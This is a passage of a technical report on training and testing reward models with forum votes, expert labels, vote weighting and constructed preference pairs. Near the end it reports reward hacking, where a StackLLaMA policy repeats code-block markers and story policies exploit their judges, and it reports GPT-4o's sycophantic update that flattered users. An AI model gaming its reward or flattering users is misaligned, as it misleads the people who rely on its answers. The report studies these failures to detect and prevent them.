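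Preference pre-training is likely to fail when the votes contain a consistent error that the expert set rarely contradicts. Suppose voters prefer confident medical answers without safety warnings, and only 70 of 7,000 expert pairs involve such a warning. Only those 70 pairs can correct what the reward model learned from thousands of vote pairs. The average score could rise while the error remains.

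### Weighting votes towards a trusted target

A team can use the expert labels to find out which votes are worth learning from, instead of training on all the votes equally and correcting the result. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) give each training pair a weight and choose the weights so that the finished model does well on a small trusted set, the target, which the model never trains on directly.

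If pair i has weight w(i), the training loss becomes

> weighted loss = w(1) × loss(1) + w(2) × loss(2) + … + w(n) × loss(n)

A weight of zero removes a pair, and a weight of 2 counts it twice. Trying every combination of weights is impossible, so the method improves them gradually:

1. Give every pair a weight of 1.
2. Train a small reward model on the weighted pairs for part of a training run.
3. Measure its loss on the target, and calculate how that loss would have changed if each pair's weight had been slightly higher.
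4. Raise the weights of pairs that would have lowered the target loss, and reduce the others, but never below zero.
5. Continue training with the new weights, starting the model afresh after each full run, until the loss on a separate set of expert pairs stops falling.
6. Train the final reward model with the weights fixed.

The calculation in step 3 is easiest to see for a single training step. Each pair pushes the model's parameters in some direction, given by the gradient of its loss, and the target set has a gradient of its own. To a good approximation,

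> change in target loss per unit of weight = −(learning rate) × (gradient of the pair · gradient of the target)

where the dot multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive, and more weight on that pair lowers the target loss. Driss and colleagues found that looking only one step ahead gave much poorer weights. They trace the effect through longer stretches, from a twentieth of a training run to all of it, which is more accurate but needs more computation.

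The main pool was 155,577 votes by Chatbot Arena visitors on machine-written answers, rather than forum upvotes. One of the two targets, "Expert", holds Arena votes on sophisticated prompts and is named for the prompts rather than the voters. The other, "STEM", is closer to curated expert labels. It combines judgements by qualified annotators on science and code with pairs of correct and incorrect mathematics solutions. It had 6,796 pairs for choosing the weights and another 6,796 for testing.

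A model with half a billion parameters, trained on the unweighted votes, had a loss of 0.663 on the STEM test, hardly better than the 0.69 it would get by scoring all responses equally. With learned weights, the loss was 0.557. The typical probability given to the preferred response rose from about 52% to 57%, which is a real improvement, but the model was still weak.

Weighting did better than deleting the pairs that seemed least useful. In a separate comparison, weighting reached a loss of 0.578. The best of three selection methods reached 0.619, and only when it kept 90% of the pairs. Keeping just 10% gave a much higher loss than using all of them. With one method, the shorter response was preferred in 81% of the selected pairs, compared with 40% in the full pool. A model trained on such a selection may learn to prefer short answers, so a team that selects pairs should check the response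 lengths afterwards.

Driss and colleagues also added 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or saboteurs. Weighting repaired the damage these votes did in almost all the mixtures they tried, and the flagged votes' weights fell as the process went on. In another test, they had Google's Gemini 3 Flash label 110,000 pairs and mixed these with 45,000 human votes. The mixture did worse than the human votes alone until weights were applied, and then it did better.

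Driss and colleagues ran the most relevant test for someone deciding whether to train on a few expert labels or use them as the target for choosing weights. They started with 33,000 Arena votes and varied the number of STEM pairs available. At every number they tried, the best result came from using 250 pairs as the target and adding the rest to the training data. A few hundred labels can therefore be enough for choosing weights, at least when the training data includes many others from the same source.

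The target can be something other than a loss. In one experiment, the target measured how closely a ranking of language models by the reward model's average scores matched a ranking based on human votes. Over nine test splits, the median correlation between the rankings was 0.83 without weights and 0.95 with weights chosen for this target. A reward model trained directly on the ranking measure did worse than one trained the ordinary way, so the measure was useful only for choosing weights.

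### When weighting can and cannot help

Driss and colleagues argue mathematically that weighting can remove consistent errors that later fine-tuning leaves behind. They study linear regression in which half the training labels are correct and the other half contain a small error tied to an irrelevant feature. As the training set grows, fitting all the data and then fine-tuning on a small target set still leaves an error of at least a fixed multiple of the square of the label error. Choosing the training subset that gives the lowest loss on the target set removes the error entirely. The proof assumes a perfect search through all subsets of a given size, which no real method can do, and it covers linear regression rather than reward models.

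The proof also depends on half the labels being correct. Weights can't reverse a preference, and they can't supply one that no voter expressed. Take two communities of equal size that vote on similar pairs of answers, and suppose that a share p₁ of voters in the first and p₂ in the second prefer A. With weights w₁ and w₂, the share for A in the training data is

> (w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂) / (w₁ + w₂)

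which always lies between p₁ and p₂. If the shares are 75% and 40%, equal weights give 57.5%, and weights of 2 and 0.5 give 68%. If the shares are 45% and 30%, no choice of weights brings the total above 45%, so a model trained on these pairs will prefer B even if every expert prefers A. Weighting is useful when some voters are right and others wrong, and the method can find pairs that teach the right preference. It can't correct a bias that all the voters share.

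The method can also fit the target too closely. With all 155,577 votes and the "Expert" target of 3,000 pairs, the first few adjustments lowered the loss on new pairs, but further ones lowered it only on the target. This is to be expected when the method adjusts a separate weight for every vote pair, because it is fitting over 150,000 numbers to 3,000 examples. The separate set in step 5 is therefore essential.

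A simpler version learns one formula that calculates each pair's weight from 4,608 numbers representing the prompt and the two responses. The formula has 4,609 adjustable values, however large the pool is. It did about as well as learning a separate weight for each pair. A formula learned with the half-billion-parameter model on a pool of about 50,000 pairs also improved models of up to 7 billion parameters, including on votes that weren't used to learn it. A team could in principle apply such a formula to millions of forum votes, but these experiments don't show whether that would work.

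### Adding pairs that votes never supply

Forum voters compare answers to the same question, nearly all written by people trying to address it. A reward model trained on these votes may get no examples of irrelevant answers or good machine-written ones. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) constructed the missing pairs in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*. Each of their "axioms" combines a rule about which of two answers should win with a way to produce examples.

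They started with votes on 905,000 Stack Exchange questions and a language model with only 220 million parameters. The model trained on votes alone had an absurd fault: on average, it scored ChatGPT answers based on relevant evidence below human answers to a different question. Rosset and colleagues then added five kinds of pair:

- For relevance, an answer to the question beats an answer to a similar question. They chose the irrelevant answers in proportion to their upvotes, so that the model couldn't recognise them by poor writing.
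- For grounding, a ChatGPT answer written with search results beats one written without them, or a weak human answer.
- For truthfulness, a good answer beats a copy in which ChatGPT has falsified the claims one by one while keeping them believable.
- For choice of evidence, an answer based on relevant passages beats one based on irrelevant passages.
- For thoroughness, ChatGPT's combination of the two most popular answers beats any less popular answer.

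Their loss differs from Bradley–Terry. It is

> loss = max(0, m − (score of preferred answer − score of other answer))

so a pair stops affecting the model once its scores are at least m apart. For votes, m is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two totals, which is 1 for 100 votes against 10. For constructed pairs, m is always 0.25.

The table shows the results as each rule was added in turn, with the same number of training steps each time. The first results column measures how high the model ranks the most upvoted answer among other answers and about 40 irrelevant ones. A score of 100 would mean that answer always came first, and 50 that it always came second. The last column measures the model's agreement with paid judges who compared machine-written answers for 500 difficult questions.

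| Training pairs | Ranking of the top answer | Prefers relevant evidence | Prefers the combined answer to the top human one | Agrees with judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 31.2 | 30.9% | 25.7% | 38.3% |
| + relevance | 64.3 | 52.8% | 47.0% | 34.2% |
| + grounding | 65.5 | 82.3% | 66.3% | 56.5% |
| + truthfulness | 65.3 | 76.0% | 58.2% | Not reported |
| + choice of evidence | 65.8 | 91.4% | 59.7% | 65.9% |
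| + thoroughness | 64.6 | 92.8% | 97.4% | 66.8% |

The relevance pairs taught the model to reject answers to other questions, but its agreement with the judges fell further below chance. Grounding brought agreement above chance and, according to Rosset and colleagues, was the last addition the model needed to rank the different kinds of answer sensibly. The pairs about evidence improved the choice of evidence and agreement with the judges. Thoroughness had a very large effect on the combined answers but raised agreement by less than a point.

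The truthfulness pairs are harder to defend. Adding them lowered the figures in both middle columns, and none of the published tests covers falsified answers, so there is no direct evidence that the model got better at spotting falsehoods. The order of the additions also matters, because grounding was the first rule to supply machine-written answers. Any rule that supplied good ones might have had much of the same effect.

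A check of the constructed pairs supports this suspicion. Rosset and colleagues asked people to judge samples of each type of pair and dropped any type whose intended winner won less than 70% of the time. ChatGPT's answers with search results beat its answers without them only 57.4% of the time, so this rule should have excluded the most direct test of grounding. In the types that passed, the answers with search results beat weak human answers 88.8% of the time and irrelevant ones 83.9% of the time. A reward model trained on those pairs learns to prefer a good machine answer to a bad human one, which is useful but has little to do with evidence.

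The check was noisy for some types of comparison. In about a quarter of cases, the judges preferred an answer to a related question over the most popular answer to the actual question. They preferred the popular human answer to a falsified one only 61.0% of the time, so that type of comparison should also have been dropped. Because people have trouble spotting believable errors, a team that writes a rule about truth should have specialists check it.

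Training on constructed pairs can also make a model favour the constructed answers more often than people do. People preferred ChatGPT's combined answer to the top human answer 80.3% of the time, but the final model did so 97.4% of the time, and a 7-billion-parameter version 99.0%. The model had probably learned to recognise the style of the combined answers, and would score an answer in that style highly even when it was worse. Rosset and colleagues noticed that their larger model was overfitting to the style and length of machine answers, and tried setting m from GPT-4's scores for each pair. This lowered the 99.0% to 59.0%, which is too low if people's choices are the standard.

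(They also present their model as better than GPT-4 at matching the judges, with 66.8% against 65.4%. GPT-4 called a tie in 8.9% of comparisons, which the reward model almost never does, so this small lead means little.)

WorldPM also learned from Stack Exchange votes, but it was already good at spotting off-topic answers before any curated training, so training on votes alone does not always cause this fault. Its models were at least seven times as large as the small votes-only model. Size alone may not explain the difference, because an older 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on Stack Exchange did even worse than the small model at ranking the most popular answer. A team should check whether its own model has the fault before constructing pairs to repair it.

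### What each method needs

The methods differ more in computation than in the number of expert labels they need, since every method also needs some expert labels for testing. The 15 million WorldPM pairs contain about 30 billion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, one pass takes roughly 900 chip-hours for a 7-billion-parameter model and 9,000 for one with 72 billion. Training on a third as many pairs would take a third as many chip-hours.

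| | Votes first, experts second | Weighting votes | Constructed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels, besides a final test set | Gains with as few as 500 pairs, and clear gains with 7,000 | 250 to about 7,000 for the target, plus about 100 to decide when to stop | None for training, but 50 to 550 pairs to check each type |
| Computing | One pass over all the votes at full model size, reusable for later expert sets | About 50 to 60 GPU-hours to learn weights for 40,000 to 77,000 pairs with a small model, then normal training | Normal training, plus a language model to write tens of thousands of answers |
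| Knowledge of the votes' faults | None in advance, but the expert pairs must contradict the faults | None in advance, but the target must show the faults and some votes must be free of them | The team must know each fault and be able to state a rule against it |

Preference pre-training is the simplest of the three methods when the votes are mostly sound and expert labels are scarce. Weighting makes more sense when the votes vary in quality and nobody knows which ones to trust. Only constructed pairs can teach the model something absent from both the votes and the expert labels, but the team must first notice what is missing.

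None of these experiments compares all three methods on the same votes and expert labels, so choosing between them still rests partly on judgement. A team could also combine them by adding constructed pairs to the votes and using an expert target to set each pair's weight, which might limit the damage from a badly written rule. The Gemini result makes this plausible, since machine-made labels made results worse without weighting and better with it, although those were new labels on existing answers rather than newly written answers.

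## Testing whether the model learned quality or appeal

A reward model trained on votes can do well on every test built from votes and still prefer the wrong answers, because voters favored appealing answers in both the training and the held-out data. The best reward model that Fein and colleagues trained on LitBench correctly predicted 78% of held-out votes. How often an editor would agree with its choices depends on how often editors agree with the votes and whether the model repeats the voters' mistakes.

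### What 78% on held-out votes is worth

Suppose that experts agree with the votes on 70% of pairs. (This figure is assumed, as LitBench has no expert labels to compare with its votes.) Taking the experts as the standard, the model is right in two situations: when it sides with voters who are right, and when it goes against voters who are wrong. If it goes against the voters equally often in both situations, it matches the experts with probability

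> 0.78 × 0.70 + 0.22 × 0.30 = 0.61

A reported accuracy of 78% would then mean 61% by the standard that matters.

Shared biases change this result. Let x be the share of all pairs on which the voters are wrong and the model goes against them. The voters are right and the model agrees with them on a share of 1 − 0.22 − 0.30 + x, so

> agreement with experts = 0.48 + 2x

Since x can range from 0 to 0.22, the model's agreement with experts can range from 48% to 92%. The next table shows three cases with 200 pairs.

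| The model | Sides with voters when they are right (140 pairs) | Sides with voters when they are wrong (60 pairs) | Accuracy on votes | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes against voters equally often in both | 109 | 47 | 78% | 61% |
| Has learned the voters' bias | 102 | 54 | 78% | 54% |
| Avoids half of the voters' mistakes | 126 | 30 | 78% | 78% |

Held-out votes can't show whether a reward model learned quality or appeal. A team that has done a blind audit can find out by running the model on the audited pairs and counting the two groups separately.

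The two percentages are informative even without that count. If the voters' mistakes were random, a model could do no better than always choosing the experts' answer, which would match only 70% of the votes. A model that reaches 78% must therefore have learned to predict some of the mistakes. Experts are inconsistent too, which makes the votes look less accurate than they are. But if these experts were as inconsistent as the specialists in the long-form answer study, the votes would be right about 76% of the time, still below 78%. So a model that matches the votes more often than the experts do has probably learned something that experts don't value. Both percentages must come from the same pairs, because filtering can make votes much easier to predict.

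Using a second language model as the expert doesn't solve the problem, because language models share biases. Agreement between two of them is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Gehrmann asked several models whether summaries were supported by their source articles. They matched the human labels 70% to 74% of the time, and two of the strongest, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the same answer 89% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, two models that accurate would agree only about 60% of the time. Some of the shared mistakes may really be errors in the labels, since human raters agreed with each other in only 73% of cases, but Gehrmann thinks the models look for similar features.

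### Comparing with expert judgements

The first test is to compare the reward model's choices with expert judgements in the same domain. For creative writing, a team can start with WritingPreferenceBench, a public test set from *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025) with 1,200 pairs of responses in English and 600 in Chinese. Two creative writing instructors drafted the tasks, and 20 language models wrote the responses. After software removed responses with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt, 11 annotators scored the rest from 0 (unusable) to 3 (publishable). A pair entered the set if at least two of three annotators preferred the same response, the scores were at least a point apart, and the lengths were not too different.

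The annotators whom Ying and colleagues call experts passed a test in criticising creative texts and had eight hours of training. In this report's terms, they are well-trained annotators rather than specialists such as editors or novelists.

Four ordinary reward models, which return a single score, averaged 52.7% on this test, little better than guessing. One of them reached 62.6% in English, which is clearly above chance with 1,200 pairs. The average may be slightly off, because two models have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Three generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before choosing, did better, averaging 64.6% over both languages. The paper's headline figure of 81.8% is the English score of the best one.

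The reported differences between genres are less reliable. One model scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing, but these percentages are consistent with sets of only 11 and 13 pairs.

Wang and colleagues, who trained reward models on HelpSteer3's written reasons, provide the best available comparison between votes and annotators. They ran the same models on both LitBench and WritingPreferenceBench.

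| Model | LitBench (votes) | WritingPreferenceBench (trained annotators) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5 | 76.2% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 63.7% |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion parameters | 71.6% | 45.0% |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion parameters | 71.4% | 59.7% |
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 65.9% | 53.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 62.1% | 63.9% |

ArmoRM predicted Reddit votes nearly as well as Gemini, but more than half the time it chose the response that the annotators had rejected. Another model had the best WritingPreferenceBench score of the 22 models Wang and colleagues tested, but one of the lower LitBench scores. How well a model predicts votes is therefore a poor guide to how well it agrees with trained annotators.

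The general drop from the first column to the second is weaker evidence, because the two tests also contain different texts. LitBench has stories by people, while WritingPreferenceBench has machine-written responses in 51 categories, including slogans and product manuals, and its pairs may be harder to judge.

None of the models in the table was trained on forum votes alone, and neither study tested LitBench's reward model on WritingPreferenceBench. We therefore don't know how a model trained only on votes would do. Fein and colleagues have released their reward models, so a team could easily run this test itself.

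Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) come a little closer in *EnGRICH*. Their 60,000 training pairs include LitBench votes, and they report improvements on seven benchmarks, including LitBench and a second writing test, WQ-Arena. But they were testing a way of learning from written critiques, and they don't compare training with and without the votes. WQ-Arena draws on Chatbot Arena (now LM Arena), so it doesn't provide expert labels either.

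*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents StoryRMB, another recent test set, whose labels came partly from language models. It contains 1,133 sets of four stories, and a reward model has to pick the best story in each set. Four language models ranked the machine-written stories, and people then checked the rankings or, where the models disagreed strongly, ranked the stories themselves. The best existing model, GPT-4o, chose correctly 66.3% of the time. ArmoRM scored 49.7%, and three others scored below 22%, worse than the 25% expected from guessing.

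Xia and colleagues' own reward model reached 75.0%, but this is hardly evidence that votes make good training labels. Only about 6,000 of its 100,000 training pairs came from reader counts on a Chinese literary site. Language models helped make or label the rest, many of which combine a human story with a deliberately worsened version written by a language model.

Existing reward models did worse on StoryRMB sets where a person wrote the best story and language models wrote the others. A team whose reward model will score both human and model writing should report results on these sets separately. But the human story always wins in these sets, so a reward model may be able to pick the best story just by recognising human writing, as in the PRMB counselling benchmark.

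A team should check where a benchmark's labels came from before relying on it. *UniCreative* (2026) describes LitBench's preferences as "expert-annotated", although they come from Reddit votes. A reader who trusted that description could mistake a model's success at predicting votes for proof that experts would agree with its judgements.

The prompts given to a language model judge need the same check. Fein and colleagues wrote six prompts for their judges, some asking which story was better and others asking which would get more upvotes on Reddit, and used whichever best predicted the votes. A judge's LitBench score may therefore measure how well it predicts what Reddit users like. Asking one model both questions about each pair is an easy way to find pairs where quality and appeal may differ. Specialists could look at those pairs first, though a sample chosen this way can't be used to estimate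 an overall agreement rate.

### Testing on machine-written responses

The second test uses the kind of text that the reward model will score in practice. A model trained on forum posts has learned mostly from human writing, so it may score machine-written text inaccurately. The votes-only model, for example, scored well-grounded ChatGPT answers below irrelevant human ones.

Fein and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 LitBench prompts, then ranking the stories with their 8-billion-parameter reward model. For each prompt, 10 to 13 people from a group of 46 crowdworkers in the United States and Britain compared the highest-ranked story with the lowest-ranked one. They chose the highest-ranked story 57% of the time and the lowest-ranked one 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the untrained judges on LitBench, did no better than chance.

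This suggests that some of what the model learned from votes applies to machine-written stories, but the effect is small. The readers compared the top and bottom stories in each ranking, which should be the easiest for a good reward model to order correctly. The result is also less certain than it would be if the several hundred judgements covered more than 40 prompts. The margin of error is about 5 points if readers of the same pair judged independently, and about 15 if they always agreed, so the true preference could be close to even. The readers were lay people rather than experts.

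In a more informative design, Xia and colleagues had a language model write 16 stories for each of about 100 premises. Two annotators independently ranked all 16, and a senior annotator settled their disagreements. Because every story has a human rank, a new reward model can be tested by checking the rank of the story it picks, without collecting new judgements. In comparisons with other reward models, Xia and colleagues' own model picked the lower-ranked story in fewer than 30% of cases. A team testing for quality would want specialists to do the ranking.

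The team can also repeat best-of-N with different values of N. In the earlier formula, score = quality + c × appeal, suppose that quality and appeal vary equally between responses, follow normal distributions and have correlation ρ. The average quality of the chosen response, measured in standard deviations above the average response, is

> m(N) × (1 + cρ) / √(1 + c² + 2cρ)

where m(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. For 16 responses, m is 1.77. A model that scores only quality (c = 0) gains the full 1.77. With c = 1 and no correlation it gains 1.25, so a model that likes appeal can still be useful. If appealing answers tend to be worse, with a correlation of −0.5, the gain is zero for c = 2 and −0.33 for c = 3. In that last case, a larger N gives worse answers with higher scores.

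In programming and mathematics, it is easy to check whether a reward model learned quality or appeal, because software can test the answers. Wang and colleagues compared a reward model trained only on preference labels with one also trained on human critiques. They used each to choose among answers from the same language model.

| | One answer | Best of 8, labels only | Best of 8, labels and critiques |
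|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (HumanEval+) | 77.1% | 75.0% | 86.0% |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 62.9% | 66.0% | 67.6% |
| Open questions (Arena-Hard) | 3.4% | 4.3% | 4.6% |

With the labels-only model, the programs got slightly worse as N rose from 2 to 4 to 8, while the answers to open questions got better, as judged by a language model. We would expect this pattern if the score rewards appeal. But HumanEval+ has only 164 problems, so the fall from 77.1% to 75.0% is a difference of three or four problems and may be luck. The 11-point gap between the two reward models is much harder to explain by luck.

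### Training a policy and watching it

In the third test, the team trains a policy with the reward model and tracks the results. This is the most demanding test because the policy's responses keep shifting toward higher scores and may soon look unlike anything in the training pairs.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, did this with LitBench. Their reward models were judges: language models that read two stories and named the better one. Some judges gave only the verdict, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The experiment had four stages:

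1. They trained a reference judge with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 vote-labelled pairs. It agreed with 79% of the votes on 1,000 held-out pairs.
2. The reference judge labelled about 21,800 pairs of human stories, and the researchers trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on these labels.
3. Each smaller judge trained a policy. The policy wrote two new stories for a prompt, the judge chose one, and DPO made the policy more likely to write stories like the winner.
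4. Every ten training steps, they saved a set of the policy's stories. The reference judge compared these sets with one another, and the researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess.

In an Elo system, the probability that A beats B is

> 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rating of A − rating of B) / 400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 300 means winning 85%.

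On fixed pairs of human stories, reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge more often than verdict-only judges of the same size did. But when the judges were used to train policies, the best rating was usually higher with a verdict-only judge. The table shows the best rating with a verdict-only judge minus the best rating with a reasoning judge, with sizes in billions of parameters.

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of the verdict-only judge | 95% interval |
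|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 | 4 | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 | 0.6 | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 | 1.7 | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 | 4 | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 | 8 | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 | 14 | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 | 4 | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The verdict-only judges led in seven of the eight settings, and in five of them the whole interval is above zero. These intervals cover only the uncertainty in the comparisons between stories. Each judge was trained only once per setting, so the intervals don't show how much the results would differ in a repeated run.

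A more accurate judge can also train a worse policy when the comparison is among reasoning judges of the same size. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

In one run, a 4-billion-parameter policy was trained with a reasoning judge of the same size. Its rating from the reference judge reached 803 after 320 steps, then fell to 501 by step 460, a gap at which the earlier stories would beat the later ones 85% of the time. Over the same steps, its rating from the smaller judge used in training rose from 1,808 to 1,972, so a team watching only that judge would have seen steady progress. The two scales are separate, so only the directions can be compared.

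The exact final rating means little because the ratings fluctuated. Ten steps earlier, this policy was rated 577. But the fall from 803 is much larger than that fluctuation.

Larger policies peaked earlier in training. With the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the largest policy peaked at about step 130, while the two smallest were still near their best at the end. This could mean that stronger policies find a judge's weaknesses sooner, although Raychev and colleagues did not test the cause. A team that tests its reward model on a small policy could therefore miss a failure that appears when training the full-size one.

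The study's main limitation is that its reference judge learned from Reddit votes. A rising rating means that the stories are closer to what this judge predicts Reddit readers will upvote. The study therefore cannot show whether quality, as experts would rate it, rose or fell. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the reference judge gave verdicts without reasoning. It may have favoured policies trained by judges of the same type.

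A different judge, a much larger language model from the same Qwen family, compared the best stories from the two kinds of training on 40 prompts in each of two settings. It chose those from the verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, or 52.5%. The 95% interval runs from 42% to 63%, so this check neither confirms nor refutes the main result.

High ratings can also hide repetition across stories. In one setting with a verdict-only judge, 94% of the policy's highest-rated stories began with the same line. The reference judge compared only two stories at a time, so it could rate each one highly without detecting a formula that a human reader would notice after three or four stories.

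Despite these limits, the finding holds that accuracy on fixed pairs is a poor guide to how a reward model will work in training. The smaller judges had learned from the reference judge's labels, but they still led policies to write stories that the reference judge rated lower. The gap could easily be larger with a standard that differs more from the training labels, such as the ratings of a panel of editors.

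### Two cases of optimising for approval

In 2023, Beeching, Belkada and colleagues at Hugging Face published *StackLLaMA*, a guide to training a language model on Stack Exchange votes. They started with Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and scored the answers with Askell and colleagues' rounded logarithm of votes. Their reward model correctly predicted which of two answers had the higher score 67% of the time. They then used it to train the language model with PPO.

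In some runs, the reward suddenly jumped, and the team found that the text was mostly the mark that opens a block of code, repeated. Answers with code usually get more votes on Stack Exchange, so the reward model had learned to score this mark highly, whether or not any code followed. The team reports that this was rare and that the penalty for moving too far from the starting model should normally prevent it.

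The reward model had learned a real pattern in the votes, since answers with code do tend to be more useful on a programming site. That pattern stopped holding once a policy could produce the marker for code without any actual code. Accuracy on held-out votes would not have revealed this, because no voter had seen such an answer.

The second case was harder to spot because each output looked fine on its own. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed doubtful plans, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened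 the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results, and later called that the wrong decision.

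The update used ratings from people in conversation with the model, which differ from forum votes. Someone who presses thumbs-up is judging an answer to their own question, often about their own plans, and may enjoy being praised. Most forum voters are bystanders, who gain nothing when an answer flatters the person who asked. A reward model trained on forum votes is probably more likely to favour opinions the community already holds. A test that measures only flattery of the user could miss this, so the team should also include questions on which experts disagree with the community's usual view.

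### Warning signs and what to do about them

| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The model predicts votes better than votes match specialists | It has learned tastes that specialists don't share | Read the pairs where specialists reject the popular answer, and relabel the kinds that recur |
| A larger N raises the score but not the specialists' rating | The top scores go to appeal | Use a smaller N, and have specialists label the highest-scoring responses for further training |
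| The score keeps rising while an independent rating falls | The policy is exploiting errors in the reward model | Return to the best earlier version, and collect new labels on the policy's current responses |
| The score jumps suddenly | The policy has found a shortcut | Stop the run and read the responses |
| Many responses share an opening, a layout or a tone | The score rewards one formula | Add pairs in which the response with that feature loses |
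| Users approve but expert testers are uneasy | The product pleases people at the expense of something they don't notice | Delay the release and build a test for what the testers describe |

Several of these signs can appear by chance, so a team needs enough comparisons to confirm one. If specialists prefer an earlier version of the policy 85% of the time, as a fall from 803 to 501 would imply, about 15 blind comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting the decline. If they prefer it 67% of the time, the same chance requires about 65. At 15 to 30 minutes each, 65 comparisons take 16 to 33 hours of specialist time, which is practical for a few versions of the policy but not for every one saved during training.

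The team can use an automatic judge to evaluate the model throughout training, and have specialists compare only the starting model, the version the judge rates highest and the final version. The judge should not have been trained on the same votes as the reward model, and should preferably come from a different model family. The specialists' comparisons could use prompts that were not used to choose between the versions. The specialists should also see about 20 responses from each version together, because they could miss a repeated opening line when comparing responses in pairs.

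When specialists find a decline, their comparisons show what the reward model got wrong about the policy's current writing. The team can add those comparisons to the training set, but then needs new ones for the next test.
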